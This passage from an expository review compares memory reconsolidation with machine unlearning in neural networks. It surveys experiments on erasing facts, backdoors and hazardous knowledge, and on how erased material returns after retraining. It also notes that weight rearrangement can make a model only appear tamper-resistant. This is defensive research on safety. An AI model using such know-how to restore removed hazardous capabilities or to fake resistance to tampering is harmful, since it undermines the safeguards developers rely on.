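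They then let the encoder, the part that compresses the input, learn as fast as the output part. The strength of B's connections in the encoder fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias no longer helped. To find out which error had caused this drop, they took the networks in which B was already suppressed, allowed the encoder to change, and trained them further in three ways.

| Further training | Strength of B's connections (0.2000 before) |
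|---|---|
| On the other 15 outputs, with B sometimes present in the input | 0.0025 |
| On the other 15 outputs, with B always absent | 0.2000 |
| On B's own output only | 0.1756 |

When B was absent, its connections did not change, as the gradient formula requires. Training on B's own output changed them only a little, probably because the suppressed output was already close to the training target. These results fit the first and second parts of the condition well.

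The first row fits less well, because B's connections nearly vanished even though its output was still suppressed. All the features share the same four numbers inside the network, so B disturbed the reconstruction of the other features, and the resulting errors weakened B's connections. Removing the suppressor is therefore not always necessary. A suppressor that blocks a computation's effect on one output may still let errors at other outputs change that computation. Overwriting depends on error reaching the old weights, and disabling the suppressor is one way to ensure that it does.

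Even then, the erasure was incomplete. A more flexible detector, which used complicated patterns in the four numbers, still scored about 0.72 at detecting B, compared with 0.93 before suppression. Adding a little random noise reduced the score to chance, so the remaining trace was faint.

The researchers also found that taking the absolute value of the suppressed signal increased B's output, but this was misleading because the output was higher for inputs with only the opposite feature, A, than for inputs with only B. In the constructed example, any response that returns when c is removed must come from the old pathway, but in a real network, a larger output might just be less accurate. A test for a hidden computation therefore has to include inputs that should not produce the response.

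### Where the analogy breaks down

The weights of an ordinary network can change at every training step, so they have no stable state for retrieval to unlock. The more common problem is that they change too easily, and a network trained on one task and then on another often loses the first. This is called catastrophic forgetting. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced a rule that slows learning in the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Lifting such a rule for chosen weights would more closely resemble destabilisation, but the stability would come from the added rule rather than from gradient descent. Similarly, *A Computational Model of Systems Memory Consolidation and Reconsolidation* (2017) reproduced reconsolidation in an artificial network by giving its connections dynamics based on those of real synapses.

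Gradient descent does not explain the ten-minute break in retrieval-extinction. An ordinary network does not change between training steps, so the length of a pause makes no difference. If the break really helps animals, the explanation must involve something the constructed example lacks, such as chemical changes at the synapse or further thought about the missing shock.

With the squared loss in the example, doubling a network's error doubles the correction to a given weight. In the latent-cause model of *The computational nature of memory modification*, however, too large an error leads the animal to start a separate memory instead of changing the old one. A network can still end up with separate computations for old and new situations, but it has no rule for starting a new one when the error is large.

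A network may also hold several copies of a computation. Copies that are active together share the error and all weaken, but if the training inputs activate only one, the others receive no correction, and a different kind of input may bring the old behaviour back. The copies need not be exact, since a large network can often reach the same answer by different routes. Such redundancy may explain why a fact erased from a small language model in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) partly returned after the researchers erased unrelated facts. Shallow erasure could also cause such returns, since *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that unrelated training can move weights back along the path the erasure took.

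The candidate condition follows from how gradient descent changes weights, so it could be right about networks even if retrieval-extinction never overwrites a fear memory in people. That biological effect is disputed, so it would be a poor reason to expect a training method to work.

### How unlearning research uses the comparison

Machine unlearning is training or direct editing intended to remove specific knowledge or behaviour from a network. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, cite retrieval-extinction. They aim to make it hard to tell from a model's outputs whether certain records were part of its training data, while keeping the model useful. They compare this with a two-step process of "blur + reinforce" in human memory, in which people make one memory less distinct and strengthen others.

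Xu and Strohmer give retrieval-extinction as one example of blurring. They treat the effect as established and list it beside two procedures in which people deliberately suppress a memory or make it less accessible. The difference between rewriting a memory and suppressing it hardly matters for their purpose, because they test for unlearned records by examining the model's outputs, and such a test cannot distinguish a rewritten memory from a well-suppressed one. The comparison with memory gives an intuition for their method, but the mathematics does not depend on it.

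*ZenBrain* (2026) takes the idea more literally, but applies it to a store of facts that an AI agent consults, not to the weights of a network. When the agent retrieves a fact, a "reconsolidation engine" compares it with new information. A prediction error below 0.1 confirms the fact, a larger one leads to an edit or a merger, and an error of 0.7 or more creates a new entry. This last rule copies the proposed upper limit on surprise quite closely. The paper also reports that the software does not yet implement the full design. The thresholds meant to protect stable memories do not prevent any overwriting, and the undo function does not restore anything.

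Other papers borrow from different theories of forgetting. *Learn to Forget* (2020) models its method on active forgetting, in which special cells are thought to break down the engram. In place of those cells, a separate program adjusts the network until it no longer shows signs of having memorised the chosen examples. *Hypnopaedia-Aware Machine Unlearning via Psychometrics of Artificial Mental Imagery* (2024) compares unlearning with motivated forgetting, the suppression of unwelcome memories. It addresses backdoors, hidden triggers that make a network misbehave, by first estimating the trigger and then training the network not to respond to it. This method is closer to a reminder before extinction than to motivated forgetting, because the trigger activates the unwanted computation while training corrects it.

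*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) draws on theories in which forgetting means weaker activation or lost connections rather than erasure. It uses them to predict that if unlearning suppresses the output but leaves the underlying pathways intact, the prompts that bring the forgotten material back should be those that activate closely related knowledge.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, penalise the growth of new suppressing influences during unlearning. This is much like holding c near zero, the second part of the candidate condition, but their work does not rely on the comparison with reconsolidation.

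A network can also be changed without training. In *AI Engram*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) borrow four criteria that neuroscientists use to identify an engram. For the concept "cat", the part of the weights that holds the concept should respond to cats and not to other things, reproduce the network's internal activity for cats, give an untrained network the ability to recognise them, and take that ability away when removed. Kwon and colleagues turn these criteria into equations, calculate which part of each layer's weights best satisfies them, and subtract it. The calculation needs pictures of cats to identify the activity that belongs to the concept, but no error has to reach the weights. The candidate condition therefore applies to erasure by training, but may not be necessary when a researcher can edit the weights directly.

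## Experiments on removing what a network has learned

A network can regain an erased item while training only on other things. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, small two-layer networks learned to detect whether an input satisfied any of several logical clauses, such as four particular variables all being true. The researchers made each network stop detecting one clause while still detecting the rest. They then trained it further and counted the rounds until it detected the erased clause at least 80% of the time.

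They compared three ways of erasing. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to increase errors on the clause. The task-vector method trains a copy to detect the clause better, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Distillation trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the old one on the other clauses.

| Erasure method | Return after training on the erased clause | Return after training only on other clauses |
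|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | All networks (median 7 rounds) | 46% of networks (median 37 rounds) |
| Task vector | All networks (median 10 rounds) | 83% of networks (median 14 rounds) |
| Distillation | All networks (median 17 rounds) | None within 60 rounds |

The last column shows the closest counterpart to a fear that returns without a new pairing of cue and shock. The clauses in these networks had no variables in common. In networks whose clauses shared variables, the erased clause returned even more often.

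Gradient ascent and the task vector had barely altered the pattern of weights that encoded the clause. The researchers also measured how much of the weights' later movement lay along the line between the erased and original versions. After task-vector erasure, the average share was between 0.91 and 1. For clauses of four to eight variables, random movement would give a share of about 0.3 to 0.4, so random drift is a poor explanation. The measure does not distinguish movement toward the original weights from movement away from them, but the return of the clause suggests that the weights moved back.

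Language models can also stop mentioning something without losing it. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) trained models to stop naming a chosen subject, then measured how much probability they gave to related words at the start of an answer. A model with 3 billion weights never named the subject but gave related words about three times as much probability as before. In a model with 8 billion weights, that probability fell by about 95%. Indirect questions still recovered information about the subject 20% of the time, down from 64%. Mahmood and colleagues describe this as weakening the trace and do not claim irreversible deletion.

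### Relearning speed as a measure of savings

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose a network counterpart of savings in animals. They retrain an unlearned network on the forgotten material and record, at each step, how far its error is above that of a fully trained network. The relearning convergence delay is the sum of these differences:

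delay = Σ (error at step t − error of a fully trained network)

Suppose two networks both get 90% of the forgotten items wrong, and a fully trained network gets none wrong. If the first network's error falls during retraining from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.1 and then 0, its errors add up to a delay of 1.4. If the second's falls from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and then 0, its delay is 2.7. The two had the same error before retraining, but the first has probably kept more of what it had learned.

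Tran and Woo treat a longer delay in relearning as better. A more informative target would be the speed at which a network that never had the material learns it, because relearning more slowly than that is as ambiguous in a network as it was in Monfils's rats. The score also depends on how badly the network performs at the start. If the researchers measure error by the loss, which has no upper limit, they can lengthen the delay just by making the network very confident in wrong answers.

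For gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss, Tran and Woo prove that

delay ≤ (steepest curvature / shallowest curvature) × (current loss − lowest possible loss)

Their unlearning method is meant to increase both terms on the right by using gradient ascent and mixing random values into the weights. However, a higher upper limit allows a longer delay but does not guarantee one.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that relearning speed can also change while the stored information stays the same. A pathway with two weights of 2 gives the same output as one with weights of 4 and 1, but gradient descent initially changes the output of the second pathway about twice as fast. By rearranging weights without changing the outputs, the researchers used little computation to make a model without safety pretraining appear as resistant as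 one with it. Slow relearning therefore does not prove that the information is missing.

The settings of the test matter too. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, mattered more than the learning rate, and that three of the five settings tried were too weak to count as a test. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), some unlearning methods slowed relearning at low learning rates, but none prevented it once the researchers tried a wide enough range of rates. Relearning does not prove that the old material survived, because a network that never had it could learn it too.

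### Making the target active before training against it

Under the candidate condition, training should change a computation more if the computation is active at the time. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues applied an early method along these lines, latent adversarial training, to language models. For each example, an algorithm finds a small change to the model's hidden activity that makes the unwanted output more likely. The researchers then train the model to give the wanted output despite that change.

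They tested the method on a 7-billion-weight model, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and computer security. After unlearning, they briefly retrained the model on a tiny sample of the removed material. The model regained on average 59.9% of its lost accuracy when unlearning had included latent adversarial training, compared with 74.7% when it had not.

The method made a bigger difference to backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with planted triggers and trained them to prefer harmless answers. In some runs they added approximate versions of the triggers, reconstructed by another team. They scored the models' answers to the real triggers, giving safer answers higher scores. Training with only the approximate triggers gave scores from −12.7 to 0.6, while adding the changes to hidden activity raised them to between 0.7 and 3.8. An approximate trigger, like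 an imperfect reminder, may not have activated the unwanted computation strongly enough.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of activation, because any disturbance during training might make a model more robust. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Sheshadri and colleagues also tried changes that did not aim at a particular unwanted output. These worked about as well as targeted changes against some jailbreaks and much worse against others, so targeting seems to help, though not always. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support, but do not confirm, the idea that the method removes the underlying circuitry.

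In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) suggest that ordinary unlearning stops too early because it makes a computation dormant, and the gradient then no longer acts on it. They therefore copy the network and retrain the copy on the unwanted material. They calculate which changes would remove the material from the copy, where the computation should be active, and make those changes to the original network. This method is called meta-unlearning.

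Their full method, MUDMAN, adds disruption masking, which allows a change to a weight only if it should also help the network's other abilities. MUDMAN also rescales the unlearning updates, which would otherwise shrink as unlearning proceeds. In tests on three small language models, it beat an earlier meta-unlearning method by 40%.

### Did activation itself matter?

Most of that improvement came from disruption masking. When Sondej and colleagues removed the parts of the method one at a time, they found that the retaught copy clearly helped in the tests on biology questions but helped in only some of the tests on Python code. It did not help when they tried to remove a tendency to give cruel answers. They suggest that such tendencies may be shallower than knowledge and skills.

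Another of their experiments gives some indirect support to the idea that activation matters. They calculated the changes once, on the original network instead of a retaught copy. They did this before any unlearning, when the unwanted computation was still fully active. At first this worked about as well as meta-unlearning. Later it worked less well, apparently because the network had changed too much for the old calculation to still apply.

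Sondej and colleagues also found that unlearning was most effective in the weights that can switch neurons off. They attribute this to inactive neurons getting no gradient, which prevents both relearning and further unlearning. If so, a network might relearn slowly because the old computation is dormant, even though many of its weights are intact.

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, offer a different explanation for why unlearned material comes back. When a network recalls a fact, most of its activity is not specific to that fact. Training a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France also weakened its knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain, by 84% as much. Retraining on other facts can then repair the general mechanisms, which also restores the forgotten fact. This could also explain why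 unrelated training revived erased clauses in the two-layer networks.

In 50 unlearning runs by Sondej and Yang, anything the model lost before its general performance had worsened by 0.1% stayed lost after retraining, but later losses were usually reversed. They found this threshold by trial and error. Their method, CIR, removes the most common patterns of activity when calculating changes to the model, so that the changes mainly affect what is specific to the target. It does not use a retaught copy of the model.

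Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, built on this method. They found that unlearning mostly altered the directions in which a model's internal activity varies most, and that relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. So they trained against the target along the less variable directions. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-weight model, on computer-security questions. To test relearning, they retrained the model on some of the facts and tested it on others, so the retraining material did not supply the answers. The model scored 57.6% before unlearning, and guessing would score 25%.

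| Unlearning method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| With less variable directions | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| With CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| With both | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Unlearning can therefore last without reteaching a copy of the network, at least for facts. Sondej and Yang expect tendencies such as deceptiveness to be harder to remove, because the network activity behind them is common across many kinds of text.

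These results leave open whether activation matters. During unlearning, the model processes sentences that contain the target facts, which should activate at least part of the old computation. The training also penalises the model's internal activity directly, rather than errors in its output, so a suppressor nearer the output cannot reduce the penalty. Both features fit the candidate condition, but the experiments were not designed to test it.

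### Replacing one association with another

Training can also give a cue a new meaning without trying to remove the old one. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to stop language models from revealing people's birthdays, email addresses and home addresses. The method trains the model on about ten sentences that give a false but plausible value. Afterwards, none of seven models revealed the true value in response to any test question. Ten false sentences were enough even when a model had learned the true value from 1,000 examples, and 100 were enough after 10,000.

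To test relearning, Ha and colleagues protected the details of five people and then retaught the model the true details of four. The model still did not output the fifth person's details. They argue that relearning works when it roughly reverses the changes made by unlearning, and that overwriting has no such simple reverse. A more mundane explanation is that one person's birthday has little to do with another's. A proper test of savings would compare how quickly the model relearns the fifth person's true birthday with how quickly it learns a birthday it had never been taught.

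They also used a statistical test that estimates whether particular text was in a model's training data. It detected the true value before Whiteout and only the false one afterwards. But the test relies on the model's output probabilities, which must add up to one, so making the false value much more likely makes the true one less likely, whether or not the old association remains.

Most of these results came from LoRA, which freezes a model's existing weights and trains a small set of additions to them. The weights that held the true association were therefore unchanged, and removing the additions would have restored it. The models still passed every test. Training all the weights led to similar conclusions, but passing these tests evidently does not show whether an association was overwritten or only masked. This may not matter for privacy, provided the model's owner merges the additions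 into the weights and deletes the original weights.

### Starting again from partly random weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network's outputs reveal what it has kept. They trained one language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they taught both models Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

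A third network started from random weights and learned to imitate the same English-only model. It later learned Korean at about the same pace as the model it had imitated. All three networks behaved alike before training on Korean, so the difference in speed must have come from what the bilingual model still stored. The researchers got the same result when they tried to remove a network's ability to multiply and divide.

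A developer would not normally have a model that had never seen the unwanted material. Lee and colleagues therefore used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher and found that a student with random weights still relearned much more slowly than its teacher. To avoid the cost of starting from nothing, they developed UNDO, which only partly resets the network before it learns from the teacher:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × random values

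The constant α sets how much of the network to reset, and β sets the size of the random values. With α at 0.6, each weight shrinks to 40% of its original value. Ignoring the random values, a pathway whose strength is the product of two weights would keep 16% of its strength. The reset damages wanted and unwanted abilities alike, and the student then recovers mainly the abilities the teacher still shows.

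More resetting made relearning slower, but repairing the network then took more computation. At its strongest, UNDO produced a network that resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. It worked less well on a ready-made model with 2 billion weights, whose score on a general knowledge test fell by about 5 percentage points. Lee and colleagues think they repaired that model on too little data.

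The candidate condition does not apply to the reset or to direct editing of the weights. The reset weakens a computation whether or not it is active, and without any error reaching it.

### A memory that allows subtraction

Removal is much simpler in some artificial memories. Fountzoulas (2026), in *Kathleen Remembers*, gave a small language model a separate store, a single list of 2,048 numbers, for facts it has seen once. To record a fact, the program combines a fixed code for the cue with a fixed code for the answer and adds the result to the list. To erase the fact, it recalculates the result and subtracts it.

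In a test with five facts, subtraction reduced recall of the chosen fact from 82.5% to 4.3%, close to the 3.8% expected by chance. Recall of the other four stayed at about 84%. Recall of the chosen fact was also at chance when Fountzoulas tested the store alone, so the fact was missing from the store itself.

This works because the codes never change and the order of the additions does not matter. Ordinary training has neither property. Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights, both starting at 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. One training step towards an output of 3 raises each weight to 1.2. A second step, towards an output of 2 for a different fact, raises each to about 1.27. Subtracting the first step's 0.2 leaves 1.07, but a network trained only on the second fact would have weights of 1.10. The second step was smaller because the first had already moved the output closer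 to 2. In a real network, many later steps build on each earlier one.

A developer who has saved an exact change to the weights can subtract it, as with Whiteout's separate additions, but the result is not clean if later training has built on the change. The task-vector method is an attempt at this kind of subtraction on ordinary weights, and the erased clause later returned in most of the two-layer networks. Ha and colleagues also tried to undo Whiteout by gradient ascent on the exact false sentences they had used, but the models produced gibberish instead of the true details.

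### What a controlled test would need

Relearning tests are better at detecting surviving learning than at proving that learning has been erased. If a network relearns something faster than a comparable network that never learned it, as Lee's bilingual model did, some of the old learning has very probably survived. Slow relearning could mean that the material is gone, but it could also mean that the neurons involved are inactive, that the weights have a different scale, or that the test was too weak.

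None of these experiments varied the parts of the candidate condition separately. A retaught copy may reactivate the target, but it does not stop a new suppressor from forming. CIR changes which weights the training affects, and UNDO avoids the issue by damaging the whole network.

In a controlled test, researchers could first teach networks a harmless invented fact. They would then freeze the weights and train a separate add-on, such as a LoRA adapter, to suppress the fact. Next, they would freeze the add-on and train the original weights not to produce the fact, varying whether the training inputs called for the fact and whether the add-on was switched on.

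| Inputs that call for the fact | Suppressing add-on | Predicted change in the old association |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Off | Weakens substantially |
| Present | On | Changes little, unless errors at other outputs reach it |
| Absent | Off | Changes little |
| Absent | On | Changes little |

Afterwards, the researchers would remove the add-on from every network and test whether the fact came back. They would also compare how these networks relearned the fact with how networks that had never learned it did so, using a range of settings chosen in advance. The weights would probably change the most in the group trained with the fact present and the add-on off, so another group should receive random changes of the same total size. This would show whether the old association weakened because training targeted it or only because the network changed a lot.

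A similar comparison could test meta-unlearning. One copy would relearn the target fact, while another would learn an unrelated fact of similar difficulty. If the changes calculated on each copy removed the target fact equally well, reactivating the old computation could not explain the benefit.
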